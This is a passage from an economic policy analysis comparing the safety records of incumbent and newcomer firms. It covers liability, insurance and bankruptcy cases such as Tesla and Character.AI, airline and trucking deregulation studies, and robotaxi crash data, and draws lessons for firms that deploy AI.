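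Nuclear power is the more alarming precedent, and Barkenbus (2018) cited it when warning against pushing self-driving cars on a sceptical public. Makarin and colleagues find that the growth of nuclear power fell immediately after Chernobyl and never recovered. They estimate that the extra air pollution has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, though they warn against taking the number literally and could not subtract the harm from any meltdowns that the slowdown prevented. Operators also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and such reactors have more accidents. Chernobyl was a far larger disaster than one road death, and fossil-fuel interests helped turn it into anti-nuclear policy. An AI accident would probably do similar damage only if it were shockingly large and AI had powerful opponents.

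A setback like this hurts every firm in the field, but the firm that caused it bears only its own share of the harm. A bankrupt start-up loses nothing more if its competitors then have to wait ten years. The threat of ruin therefore gives a newcomer too little reason to protect the technology's reputation. An incumbent that expects to sell AI products for decades has somewhat more reason to protect it.

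### Whether the label matters once other things are equal

Sceptics of the distinction point out that incumbents and newcomers rarely sell the same thing under the same conditions. Suppose most newcomers in health care sell symptom checkers that no regulator examines, while most incumbents sell scanners that have passed a pre-market review. The newcomers may well have the worse record, but an incumbent that sold an unexamined symptom checker might do no better. Competition can also matter more than whether a firm is new, as it did for the American thrifts that gambled when their business was failing. Leadership can too, because chief executives differ in whether they will stop a launch when an engineer objects.

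If this view is right, safety records should vary widely within each group, with many newcomers doing better than the average incumbent and many doing worse. The groups' averages should differ little where firms sell similar products under the same rules. A firm's record should also change when its rules, competitors or leaders change, even if its market position does not.

A substantial safety gap between incumbents and newcomers would refute this view if it ran the same way in several markets, among firms with similar products, rules and competitive pressure. It would also count against the view if a newcomer's accident rate fell steadily with its years in the market while everything else stayed the same.

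Failing to find a gap is much weaker evidence, because accidents are rare. Suppose newcomers have 30% more accidents per mile. A study that covers equal mileage for each group might count 26 accidents among newcomers and 20 among incumbents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 460 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and more if firms within each group differ a lot.

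Holding so much fixed can also hide real effects of being a newcomer. If venture capitalists tend to pick reckless chief executives, then reckless leadership is one way that being a newcomer causes accidents. A study that compares only firms with equally careful leaders would remove that effect and wrongly make newcomer status look harmless. It does make sense to hold fixed any rules that legislators set for a product regardless of who sells it. Whether to hold leadership fixed depends on the purpose. An insurer that knows nothing else about a firm may reasonably judge it by whether it is a newcomer, while a regulator who can inspect the firm's safety practices should give those more weight.

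### Where the three views part

All three views allow for careful newcomers and careless incumbents. They disagree on four questions that evidence could help to settle.

| Question | Incumbents are safer | Newcomers are as safe | The label misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for harm? | Incumbents can pay for the damage, so they take more care | A newcomer can lose its whole business, which is deterrent enough | Assets and insurance matter, and either kind of firm may have them |
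| Does inexperience cause accidents? | Yes, and accident rates should fall with years in the market | Old habits can do as much harm | It varies within each group, because newcomers can hire experienced people |
| Do rules explain the gap? | Only in part, so a gap should remain under equal rules | Yes, and incumbents may have helped to shape the rules | Largely, so equal rules should remove most of it |
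| Does experience with regulators help? | Yes, because firms learn which hazards regulators look for | It may bring influence more than safety | It helps any firm that has it, including a newcomer that hires former officials |

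## Who pays for harm when the firm has little to lose

The two main liability rules in American law both work badly against a firm that can't pay, because the threat of a lawsuit makes a firm careful only if it has something to lose. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Malpractice suits against doctors are mostly decided under negligence, while makers of defective products often face strict liability. Courts are still working out which rule applies to AI software.

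### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. A firm deciding whether to pay for a precaution is in the same position. Let c be the yearly cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ the yearly chance of an accident without and with it, and L what the firm itself would lose in an accident. A firm that cares only about its average profit takes the precaution if

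c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

If the firm could pay for all the harm, L is the harm. Otherwise L is only what the firm owns.

Suppose an AI system could do $100 million of harm, and a $2 million precaution would cut the yearly risk from 5% to 1%. The precaution prevents $4 million of expected harm a year, twice its cost, so any firm should take it. Under strict liability, three firms would decide as follows.

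| Firm | What it would lose in an accident | Expected yearly saving from the precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million in assets | $100 million | $4 million | Yes |
| $30 million in assets | $30 million | $1.2 million | No |
| $10 million in assets, $60 million in future profits | $70 million | $2.8 million | Yes |

Dividing the cost by the reduction in risk ($2 million ÷ 0.04) gives a threshold of $50 million. A firm that would lose less than that if the harm occurred saves money by not reducing the risk.

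The third firm takes the precaution because of its franchise value, the profits it expects to earn in future. Keeley looked for the same influence in banks. Those profits give the firm a reason to be careful, but they would not help it pay victims. If the accident happened anyway, the victims would share $10 million, a tenth of their losses. If the firm's expected profits fell to $35 million, it would have only $45 million at stake and would drop the precaution.

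Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so the precaution removes its whole 5% risk of having to pay. Ignoring franchise value, the threshold falls to $40 million. A firm with $45 million would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, and a firm with $30 million would not take it under either. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, qualifies Shavell's comparison for precautions that cost money, which leave a firm with less to pay its victims. In this example, that lowers the strict-liability threshold only slightly, to $49.5 million. A more serious difficulty with negligence is that a court has to know what proper care is, and a new kind of AI system may have no accepted standard of testing.

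Firms with few assets also have too much reason to enter dangerous businesses. Without the precaution, the $30 million firm causes $5 million of expected harm a year but bears only $1.5 million of it. A product that earned $2.5 million a year before accidents would therefore look profitable to the firm, even though safety spending and expected harm would total $3 million a year with the precaution, more than the product earns.

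### Whether large firms pass danger to small ones

If small firms are partly sheltered from damages, a large firm can gain by having a small one do its dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this by comparing growth in the number of small firms in more and less hazardous American industries. They studied work that can cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company time to reorganize before anyone sues. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. Rausser, in the summary of a research grant, writes that a large firm can hand off a hazardous process by moving it into a subsidiary with little capital, or by closing it and buying from an outside supplier with just as little.

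The estimate is open to doubt because hazardous industries may have suited small firms for other reasons, and because it is based on the number of firms rather than accidents. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* measures harm more directly, comparing toxic releases across American states and years with and without strict liability for polluters. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, once the analysis accounted for states choosing their rules partly in response to releases. Existing small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, which casts doubt on the wave of new small firms that Ringleb and Wiggins reported.

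Deployers of AI could make similar arrangements. A supermarket chain worried about driverless trucks could hire a small company to run them. Any crashes would then count against a newcomer, even though an incumbent had chosen to shift the risk to a firm with few assets. A higher accident rate among newcomers would therefore be weak evidence that incumbents are more careful, unless researchers also checked who had hired whom.

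### What contracts can and can't move

Contracts shift liability too. A person injured by an AI system can usually sue both the deployer and the developer, whatever their contract says, but the contract may decide how the two split the damages. Software sellers commonly cap what they owe a customer at about a year's fees. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a diagnostic model and a court orders it to pay a patient $20 million, the cap leaves the hospital paying nearly all of it. The developer has little money at stake, even though it may know far more about the model's faults. Some large developers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, but those promises don't cover injuries.

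A hospital with enough bargaining power can demand an indemnity, a promise that the developer will cover its losses. If the developer is a start-up with $5 million and no insurance, that promise is worth at most $5 million. So the cost tends to fall on whichever firm has money, or on the injured person if neither does.

### A defendant that can pay

Tesla is at the other extreme. In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver bent down to look for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury held Tesla 33% responsible. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo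 and $200 million in punitive damages. The driver had already settled with both plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

The trial judge refused in February to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

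Tesla was acting as an incumbent here, since it had added software to cars it already sold. It can pay the verdict in full, which is better for the victims, whereas a start-up with $30 million could have paid only about an eighth. But the money at risk did not make Tesla careful enough to satisfy the jury, which found that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make the driver inattentive. A rich firm may still take too little care, partly because many injured people never sue. Punitive damages can make up for the missing cases, so the dispute over the $200 million matters for deterrence as well as for the two plaintiffs.

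### What claimants can recover from Character.AI

Investors valued Character.AI, a newcomer whose app lets people chat with invented characters, at $1 billion in 2023. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes lawsuits by families who say that their teenage children killed or harmed themselves after using the app. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

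Character.ai held an auction in early December and announced the outcome in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, bid over $32 million for the platform. That bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain of the company's legal claims. A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Together, the bids total about a twentieth of what investors thought the company was worth three years earlier.

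Injured users will probably have to seek compensation from that money rather than from the buyer. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are generally paid first, followed by the costs of the case and some protected debts such as unpaid wages. Most people with injury claims then share what is left with the ordinary creditors.

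Suppose the sales bring in $52 million, of which $12 million goes to lawyers and creditors with priority. If the other creditors are owed $50 million in ordinary debts and $150 million in injury claims, the remaining $40 million has to cover $200 million, and a family with a $10 million claim receives $2 million. The division and the size of the injury claims are invented, but the sale proceeds are about that small. Legislators could help the family by ranking injured people ahead of lenders. Lenders would then have a reason to ask how safe a product is, though young firms would probably pay more to borrow.

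Claimants may be able to recover money from sources other than the company. Its liability insurance, if it has any, could pay some of them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Kentucky's attorney general has sued the founders as well as the company. Several families had also sued Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle a number of those cases. Claimants are in a much better position if they can recover money from a company like Google.

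The case also casts doubt on the idea that a valuable newcomer will be careful in order to protect its future. State attorneys general allege that Character.AI marketed its app as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks. If so, a billion-dollar valuation was not enough to make it careful, perhaps because its managers didn't expect the harm to threaten the business. Lawsuits also take years, and victims can collect only what the firm has left when they win. Many newcomers fail for ordinary commercial reasons before then, so even a well-funded start-up may prove judgment-proof.

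### Whether insurers can price AI risk

With insurance, a victim's compensation doesn't depend on the firm's own wealth, at least up to the policy's limit. But a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage spends 70% of the premium insuring losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

Insurance cover for AI has also become less certain. Ordinary business policies used to have no wording on AI, so policyholders could argue that they were covered. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. A bank that loses cover may take more care because its own assets are at risk, but a start-up still risks only the little it has, and the people it hurts lose what may have been their main source of compensation.

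Other insurers do cover some AI risks. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm that tests AI, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that underperform. Performance is easier to price because it can be measured. If a chatbot answers 95% of test questions correctly when the policy starts and 85% six months later, both sides can see the decline. It is much harder to estimate how often a companion chatbot will contribute to a suicide, or what a jury will award when it does.

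Insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, and some products have a better record than others. Waymo's 220 million miles of driving give an insurer a reasonable basis for estimating the risk of common crashes, though not of very rare disasters. Most chatbots have no comparable record. Damages awards are also unpredictable, which may be why a trade association for property and casualty insurers joined the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* in support of Tesla.

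AI failures can also happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and more than twenty in fewer than two years out of a thousand. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them or none, the insurer instead faces a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion bill. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs far more capital and will charge for it or cap what it pays. Insurers can price some AI risks now, mainly physical risks with a long record and failures they can test for, but their prices for shared models and new kinds of harm are still largely guesses.

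### Remedies, and which firms they burden

Compulsory insurance would make a poor firm face the expected cost of the harm it might do. In the worked example, a fair premium for $100 million of cover is $5 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it. If the insurer can check, even a firm with almost no assets will spend $2 million on the precaution to save $4 million. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same whatever the firm does, and the result is worse than having no requirement, because even the $500 million firm, which used to take the precaution, now has no money at stake and can drop it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that the requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. Insurers usually respond by leaving some of the loss with the customer,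 but that works only if the customer can pay it.

This makes compulsory insurance a better fit for robotaxis, whose miles and crashes an insurer can count, than for a medical chatbot that changes every week. Newcomers would bear most of the burden. An incumbent can often show that it could pay for harm itself, or that it has a claims history going back decades, while a newcomer must pay extra for the insurer's uncertainty. Still, a careful start-up may be able to afford a premium of one or two million dollars a year even if it could never raise $100 million of capital.

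Minimum capital rules do require that capital. In the example, a firm would need only $50 million to have a reason to take the precaution, but $100 million to compensate the victims in full. These rules don't depend on an insurer's ability to monitor the firm, but they keep out some firms that would willingly pay for the harm they can be expected to cause. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some people who could easily afford the $100,000. The burden falls almost entirely on newcomers without a rich parent company. Waymo would meet the requirement immediately, while a more careful start-up might not. The rule can also fail if a firm meets the requirement and later spends or loses the money, unless the regulator keeps checking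 or has the firm set the money aside.

Holding parent companies and suppliers liable puts more of the burden on established companies. In Shavell's analysis, this reduces risk to the degree that the parent or supplier has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent usually meets both conditions. General Motors lost heavily as the owner of Cruise, but limited liability normally protects a parent from a subsidiary's unpaid damages. Making parents pay those damages would remove much of the gain from moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. It would do less to discourage firms from moving that work to independent suppliers, unless the companies that hire them were also liable.

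For AI, the supplier with money is often the developer. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see roughly what a deployer is doing and can cut off its access. Making the developer share liability for injuries could therefore lead it to supervise start-ups and give victims someone to sue. The developer would probably also raise its prices and refuse some risky customers. This would hurt new deployers most, because an established one, such as a large hospital group, could offer to cover the losses itself. A developer that lets anyone download its model has far less control over how it is used. Holding that developer liable for every use would mostly discourage it from releasing the model, and a start-up running a downloaded copy would still need its own insurance or capital.

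## Whether new airlines and trucking firms have more accidents

American airlines and trucking companies provide one of the best records of what happens when many newcomers enter a dangerous industry at once. For decades, federal agencies decided which companies could enter, where they could operate and what they could charge. Congress removed most of these controls from airlines in 1978 and from trucking in 1980, but kept the safety rules. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reports that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. New and old firms did much the same work, and officials recorded flights and miles as well as accidents, so researchers could compare accident rates. On balance, the newcomers seem to have had serious accidents more often, but the gap is uncertain and depends heavily on what researchers count.

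### New airlines after 1978

Barnett and Higgins (1989) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell after deregulation, from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. They argued that it would have fallen further without the newcomers. In the later period the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on airlines that predated deregulation and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones, nearly fourteen times as high. But Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, points out that only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one crash each. With so few crashes, one more or one fewer would have changed the new airlines' figure a lot.

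Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones in 1982–85, looking at accidents, near collisions, federal inspections and spending on maintenance. The new airlines had a higher accident rate on average, but McKenzie (1991) notes in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* that the difference was not statistically significant. If anything, the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. Evans (1989) studied 105 airlines and found that the newcomers' accident rate was less than half that of established airlines, other things equal.

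These studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Barnett and Higgins counted deaths. Kanafani and Keeler, like Evans, counted all accidents, including those in which nobody died but someone broke a leg or the aircraft was substantially damaged. Such accidents are several times as common as fatal ones, so luck affects the totals less, but they may be a poor guide to the crashes that passengers fear most. Oster and Zorn (1989) used both measures. They found no significant difference in total accidents in 1979–85, but the newer airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, against 0.22 for the old ones. The newer airlines also had nearly four times as many accidents that began with pilot error. Perhaps their crews handled ordinary flying as well as other crews but coped worse with rare emergencies, though there were too few crashes to establish that.

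The studies also differ in which airlines they count as new. Kanafani and Keeler counted Continental as new because it had been through bankruptcy. Most studies of fatal accidents include World Airlines, which had flown charters for years before it began scheduled flights. It made so few flights that two accidents gave it a rate of more than 51 per million departures, four times the rate of the next-worst airline in Rose's data.

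A later group of newcomers also did worse on the broader measure. Savage found that new jet airlines had 7.59 accidents and lesser incidents per 100,000 departures in 1991–95, compared with 5.05 for established ones, although the new airlines' pilots broke fewer aviation rules. By then Southwest and America West, two of the most successful newcomers of the 1980s, were in the established group. If successful newcomers tend to be better run, counting them as established makes the remaining newcomers look worse, so some of the 50% gap may be a selection effect.

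### Experience, money and regulation

Rose also tested whether financial trouble leads to accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986. The model predicts an airline's accidents in a year as

expected accidents = D × exp(β₀ + β₁ × last year's profit margin + other terms)

Here D is the number of departures in thousands, and the other terms cover factors such as experience, flight length and the year. A negative β₁ means higher profits are associated with fewer accidents. The main estimate is −0.97, so if an airline's profit margin drops by 7.6 percentage points, a fairly typical variation, its accident rate the next year should be about 7.5% higher. The effect is larger when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years, which counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both profits and safety.

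The link seems strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample, where the same drop in profits predicts an accident rate about 23% higher. The largest airlines show no clear effect, perhaps because they can borrow more easily or because regulators watch them more closely. Experience, measured by the total miles an airline has ever flown, has no clear link with total accidents, but fatal accidents are roughly a fifth rarer for each additional billion miles. However, large airlines accumulate miles faster, so this result may partly reflect size.

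Savage's rough estimates make it possible to compare the harm from newness with the harm from financial trouble.

| | Extra accident risk per flight | Flights a year | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jet airlines | 50% | 145,000 | 1.3 |
| Airlines recently in bankruptcy | 15% | 960,000 | 2.5 |

By these estimates, being new raised the risk of each flight more than financial trouble did, but financial trouble caused more deaths because the troubled airlines flew far more. This fits the argument that incumbents become less careful as they lose their market. The estimate for troubled airlines is the less reliable of the two because it applies Rose's average effect to all of them, including large airlines.

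Stock-market reactions to crashes suggest that an established airline's franchise value may not make it much more careful. Borenstein and Zimmerman, whose study is described in Rose (1991), looked at fatal crashes between 1962 and 1985 and found that the airline lost an average of only 1.3% of its stock-market value on the first trading day after a crash with passengers on board. ValuJet, a newcomer, had to stop all flights after its crash near Miami in 1996, which supports the view that one accident threatens a newcomer more. But that threat had not prevented the maintenance failures that came to light afterwards.

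Regulation may explain some of the good results for newcomers in the 1980s. Evans suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) watched new airlines more closely than incumbents. According to Savage, the FAA admitted that certifying airlines took so much of its inspectors' time that routine inspections were "mostly left undone". Stricter rules also seem to have helped commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. The FAA tightened their training, maintenance and equipment rules in 1978, and their passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half what it had been in 1970–78. But the airlines were also replacing old piston-engined aircraft with safer ones, which explains part of the drop.

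### The safety learning curve in trucking

Corsi and Fanara (1988) proposed that trucking companies go through a "safety learning curve", with fewer crashes and better compliance as they gain experience. They used federal reviews from 1986–88 of companies that haul freight for hire. The Volpe Center's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998) reprints their results.

| When the company got its federal certificate | Crashes per million miles | Had a system to control driving hours | Had driver safety training |
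|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 or later | 0.81 | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| July 1980 to 1984 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Before July 1980 | 0.55 | 37.0% | 33.7% |

The newest companies crashed 47% more often per mile than the oldest. The Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, then looked for the same pattern in about 23,000 reviews from the mid-1990s. It concluded that compliance improved with experience but crash rates did not. The table shows some of its age groups. The last column divides the Volpe Center's count of violations by its number of reviews.

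| Years since registration | Crashes per million miles | Serious management violations per 1,000 drivers | The same violations per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Not calculated | 128.8 | 0.52 |
| 1–2 | 0.76 | 34.1 | 0.26 |
| 2–3 | 0.76 | 32.9 | 0.38 |
| 5–6 | 0.82 | 31.9 | 0.44 |
| 9–10 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| Over 10 | 0.68 | 3.3 | 0.23 |

Violations per driver fall by 97% as companies age, but much of that drop is probably due to company size. Companies reviewed in their first year had about four drivers each, while those over ten years old had about 70. If every company had one violation, the young ones would have about 250 per 1,000 drivers and the old ones about 14. Violations per review fall by a little over half, and not steadily. So compliance improves less with experience than it appears to when violations are measured per driver.

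New companies may become safer as they gain experience, even if the crash figures don't show it. The Volpe Center had to treat the date a company registered as the date it started, but its survey found that companies had begun interstate work an average of three years earlier. Some of the "new" companies were therefore experienced. The crash figures also leave out the first year, when inexperience might matter most.

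Later federal studies did find a link between a company's age and crashes. Heavy Duty Trucking describes one in which nearly half of new companies had crash rates in the worst band, compared with less than a quarter of experienced ones. Company size complicates this comparison too. A company with one truck that crashes once in 100,000 miles has a rate of 10 per million miles, more than ten times the average. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, says that 99% of new entrants run fewer than 15 vehicles, so it is hard to separate the effect of being new from the effect of being small.

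FMCSA compared companies that had completed its new-entrant programme within the previous two years with randomly chosen established companies that had fleets of similar size. FreightWaves' *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting worse* reports that the newer companies had twice as many crashes per 100 vehicles and nearly twice as many fatal ones. New companies may drive each truck further, which would explain part of the gap, but they would have to drive twice as far to explain all of it. This is probably the best evidence in either industry that newcomers are more dangerous.

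New trucking companies may not all become safer with time. In *An Exploratory Investigation of New Entrant Motor Carriers' Longitudinal Safety Performance*, Miller and Saldanha (2018) tracked federal safety data for a large sample of new companies and found evidence that each follows one of two safety trajectories, and that a company's size affects its trajectory. An average for each age group would hide the difference between these trajectories. The average can also improve even if no company learns, because the least safe ones go out of business.

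Some companies that appear new are "chameleon carriers", which shut down after safety violations and reopen under another name, as Lockridge (2026) explains in *New Entrants, Chameleon Carriers, and Safety*. They may make newcomers' crash rates look worse for reasons unrelated to inexperience. A bill in Congress would let the transportation secretary immediately cancel certain companies' registration numbers, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

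### What the federal programme has achieved

New trucking companies go through an 18-month federal programme that includes a safety audit. Congress ordered FMCSA in 2012 to add a written exam that companies would have to pass before starting work. The deadline was April 2014, but Lockridge reports that the agency has never introduced one. Barely half of the audits happen on time, because each year about twice as many companies enter the industry as the regulators can audit. Congress has also left the minimum insurance at $750,000 since 1985. It would be about $2.3 million if it had kept up with inflation, so a company is now less likely to be able to pay the victims of a bad crash.

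The high crash rate among companies that completed the programme shows that passing an audit does not bring a newcomer up to the incumbents' standard. The programme may still help, but there is no similar group of new companies that skipped it to compare them with. The evidence for training companies before they start work is more direct. In studies from 2006 and 2012, companies that received this training had much lower crash rates than control groups and stayed in business longer. If the companies volunteered for it, though, they may have been more careful to begin with.

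The national share of fatal truck and bus crashes that involved new entrants rose from 4.6% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2022, when those crashes killed 494 people. But there were also far more new companies, so the share could have risen even if each one was no more dangerous than before. Registrations rose from about 8,500 a month in 2019 to 17,000 a month in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*. Federal enforcement has also weakened. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) completed about 1,400 enforcement cases in fiscal 2025, down from nearly 4,000 the year before, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

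### Deaths avoided on the roads

Even if newcomers are more dangerous than incumbents, letting them in can save lives. Savage estimates that airline deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year but prevented 200 to 300 road deaths, because cheaper and more frequent flights drew people out of their cars. Most of the extra aviation deaths came from commuter airlines taking over routes from jets, and only 1.3 a year came from new jet airlines.

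The estimate of road deaths comes from a statistical model of how much Americans drove between cities. Deregulation cut fares by 8.6% after inflation and increased departures by 6.7%. According to the model, these changes reduced car travel by 2.2%. Savage then adjusts the estimate because airline passengers tend to be safer drivers than average. Other estimates vary widely. McKenzie gives one of nearly 1,700 lives saved a year, which Rose thinks is implausibly high, and a deliberately cautious one of 27, which is still more than twice the number of extra aviation deaths.

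The benefit is so large because driving was much more dangerous than flying. In the late 1980s there were 12.8 deaths per billion passenger miles in cars and 0.27 on airlines. If a new airline were 50% more dangerous than its competitors, its rate would be about 0.41. Each billion passenger miles it took from other airlines would add 0.14 deaths, and each billion it took from cars would prevent about 12.4. The new airline would save lives overall if just over 1% of its passenger miles replaced driving. Even if its passengers were good drivers with half the average risk in a car, the figure would be only about 2%.

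A regulator should therefore compare a newcomer's safety both with that of incumbents and with that of whatever its customers would otherwise have used. A robotaxi that is slightly worse than the best robotaxi may still save lives if it replaces human drivers, but it will cause more deaths if it mostly replaces bus rides. The regulator should also count the newcomer's effect on competitors. McKenzie notes that established airlines carried most of the extra traffic after deregulation, so much of the benefit came from incumbents that now had to compete. These benefits don't justify accidents that a newcomer could cheaply prevent, and they do little for passengers who switch from a safer airline without knowing that the risk is greater.

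### What carries over to AI

Some of these findings probably apply to companies that deploy AI. A newcomer with an ordinary number of minor incidents might still handle rare emergencies badly, and it could take years of use to find out. Financial pressure should affect safety too, especially at smaller companies. But the learning curve may be quite different, because software can be copied.

A new trucking company has to train each driver, and what one driver learns from a near miss may never reach the others. A company that runs driverless trucks can correct a fault once and update the whole fleet overnight. It could also start with software that another firm has tested over millions of miles. An AI newcomer might therefore catch up with incumbents in months rather than years, at least in the skills built into the software. It would still have to learn to maintain its vehicles, respond to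 a crash and deal with regulators.

Copying also spreads mistakes, which is why insurers struggle to price coverage for shared models. But a company that can update its whole fleet can also limit the damage. Suppose 1,000 trucks run the same software, and each meets a confusing road layout once a year. If a fault makes the trucks crash there every time, there will be 1,000 crashes in a year. If the company finds and fixes the fault within a week of the first crash, there will be only about 20. How quickly a company notices a problem and stops its fleet may therefore matter more than how long it has been in business.

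After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, the FAA grounded every DC-10, whichever airline owned it. Investigators later traced the probable cause to improper maintenance rather than the design. Incumbents and newcomers that use the same AI model are exposed in the same way as airlines that fly the same aircraft. The age of the software also matters, because an update can introduce a new fault into every vehicle at once. A company with ten years of experience may be running a week-old version, so researchers studying learning curves in AI should record the age of both the version and the firm.

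## Robotaxis with and without an experienced parent

Four companies with very different backing have tried to run taxis without drivers in American cities. Waymo had a rich parent with no history in transport, while Cruise belonged to General Motors (GM), which had built cars for more than a century. Uber already sold rides but had never built a car, and Tesla is itself a carmaker. Waymo has the strongest evidence of safety, although Cruise and Tesla should have the best records if experience in the car industry made newcomers safe. Waymo's evidence is stronger partly because it is the only one of the four that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for outsiders to calculate a reliable crash rate.

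### What companies must report

Engineers grade automated driving systems by how much a human must do. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system needs no human within its limits, such as the streets of one city. Waymo's cars are Level 4, while GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2.

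Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report every crash that causes an injury or any damage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, introduced a similar rule nationwide in 2021. But companies don't have to report how many miles they drive or whether a human was supervising, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Tesla has announced a few round totals, and outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most other companies.

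The crash counts are also hard to compare with those of human drivers. Until NHTSA changed its rule in 2025, a robotaxi scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. A human driver generally has to report to the police only injuries or damage above roughly $1,000, and about half of all crashes go unreported. For Level 2 systems, NHTSA asks for reports only of serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. A carmaker that sells driver assistance will therefore report fewer crashes than a robotaxi company even if their cars crash equally often.

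### Waymo's crash rate

IIHS tried to correct for these differences. It took the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) and others sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, involved no real crash or occurred with the automation switched off. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted any crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Of the 736 crashes, 22% met this standard: 89 involving Waymo's cars, 50 involving Cruise's, 10 involving Zoox's and 10 involving other companies'.

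Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened with no human driver, over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Chance could have changed the count of 64 by about 16 in either direction, so the true reduction was probably between 60% and 76%. The researchers' judgements could also be wrong, but if they had wrongly excluded as many of Waymo's driverless crashes as they counted, its rate would still have been 37% below the human one. The method may also understate Waymo's advantage, because many people fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would.

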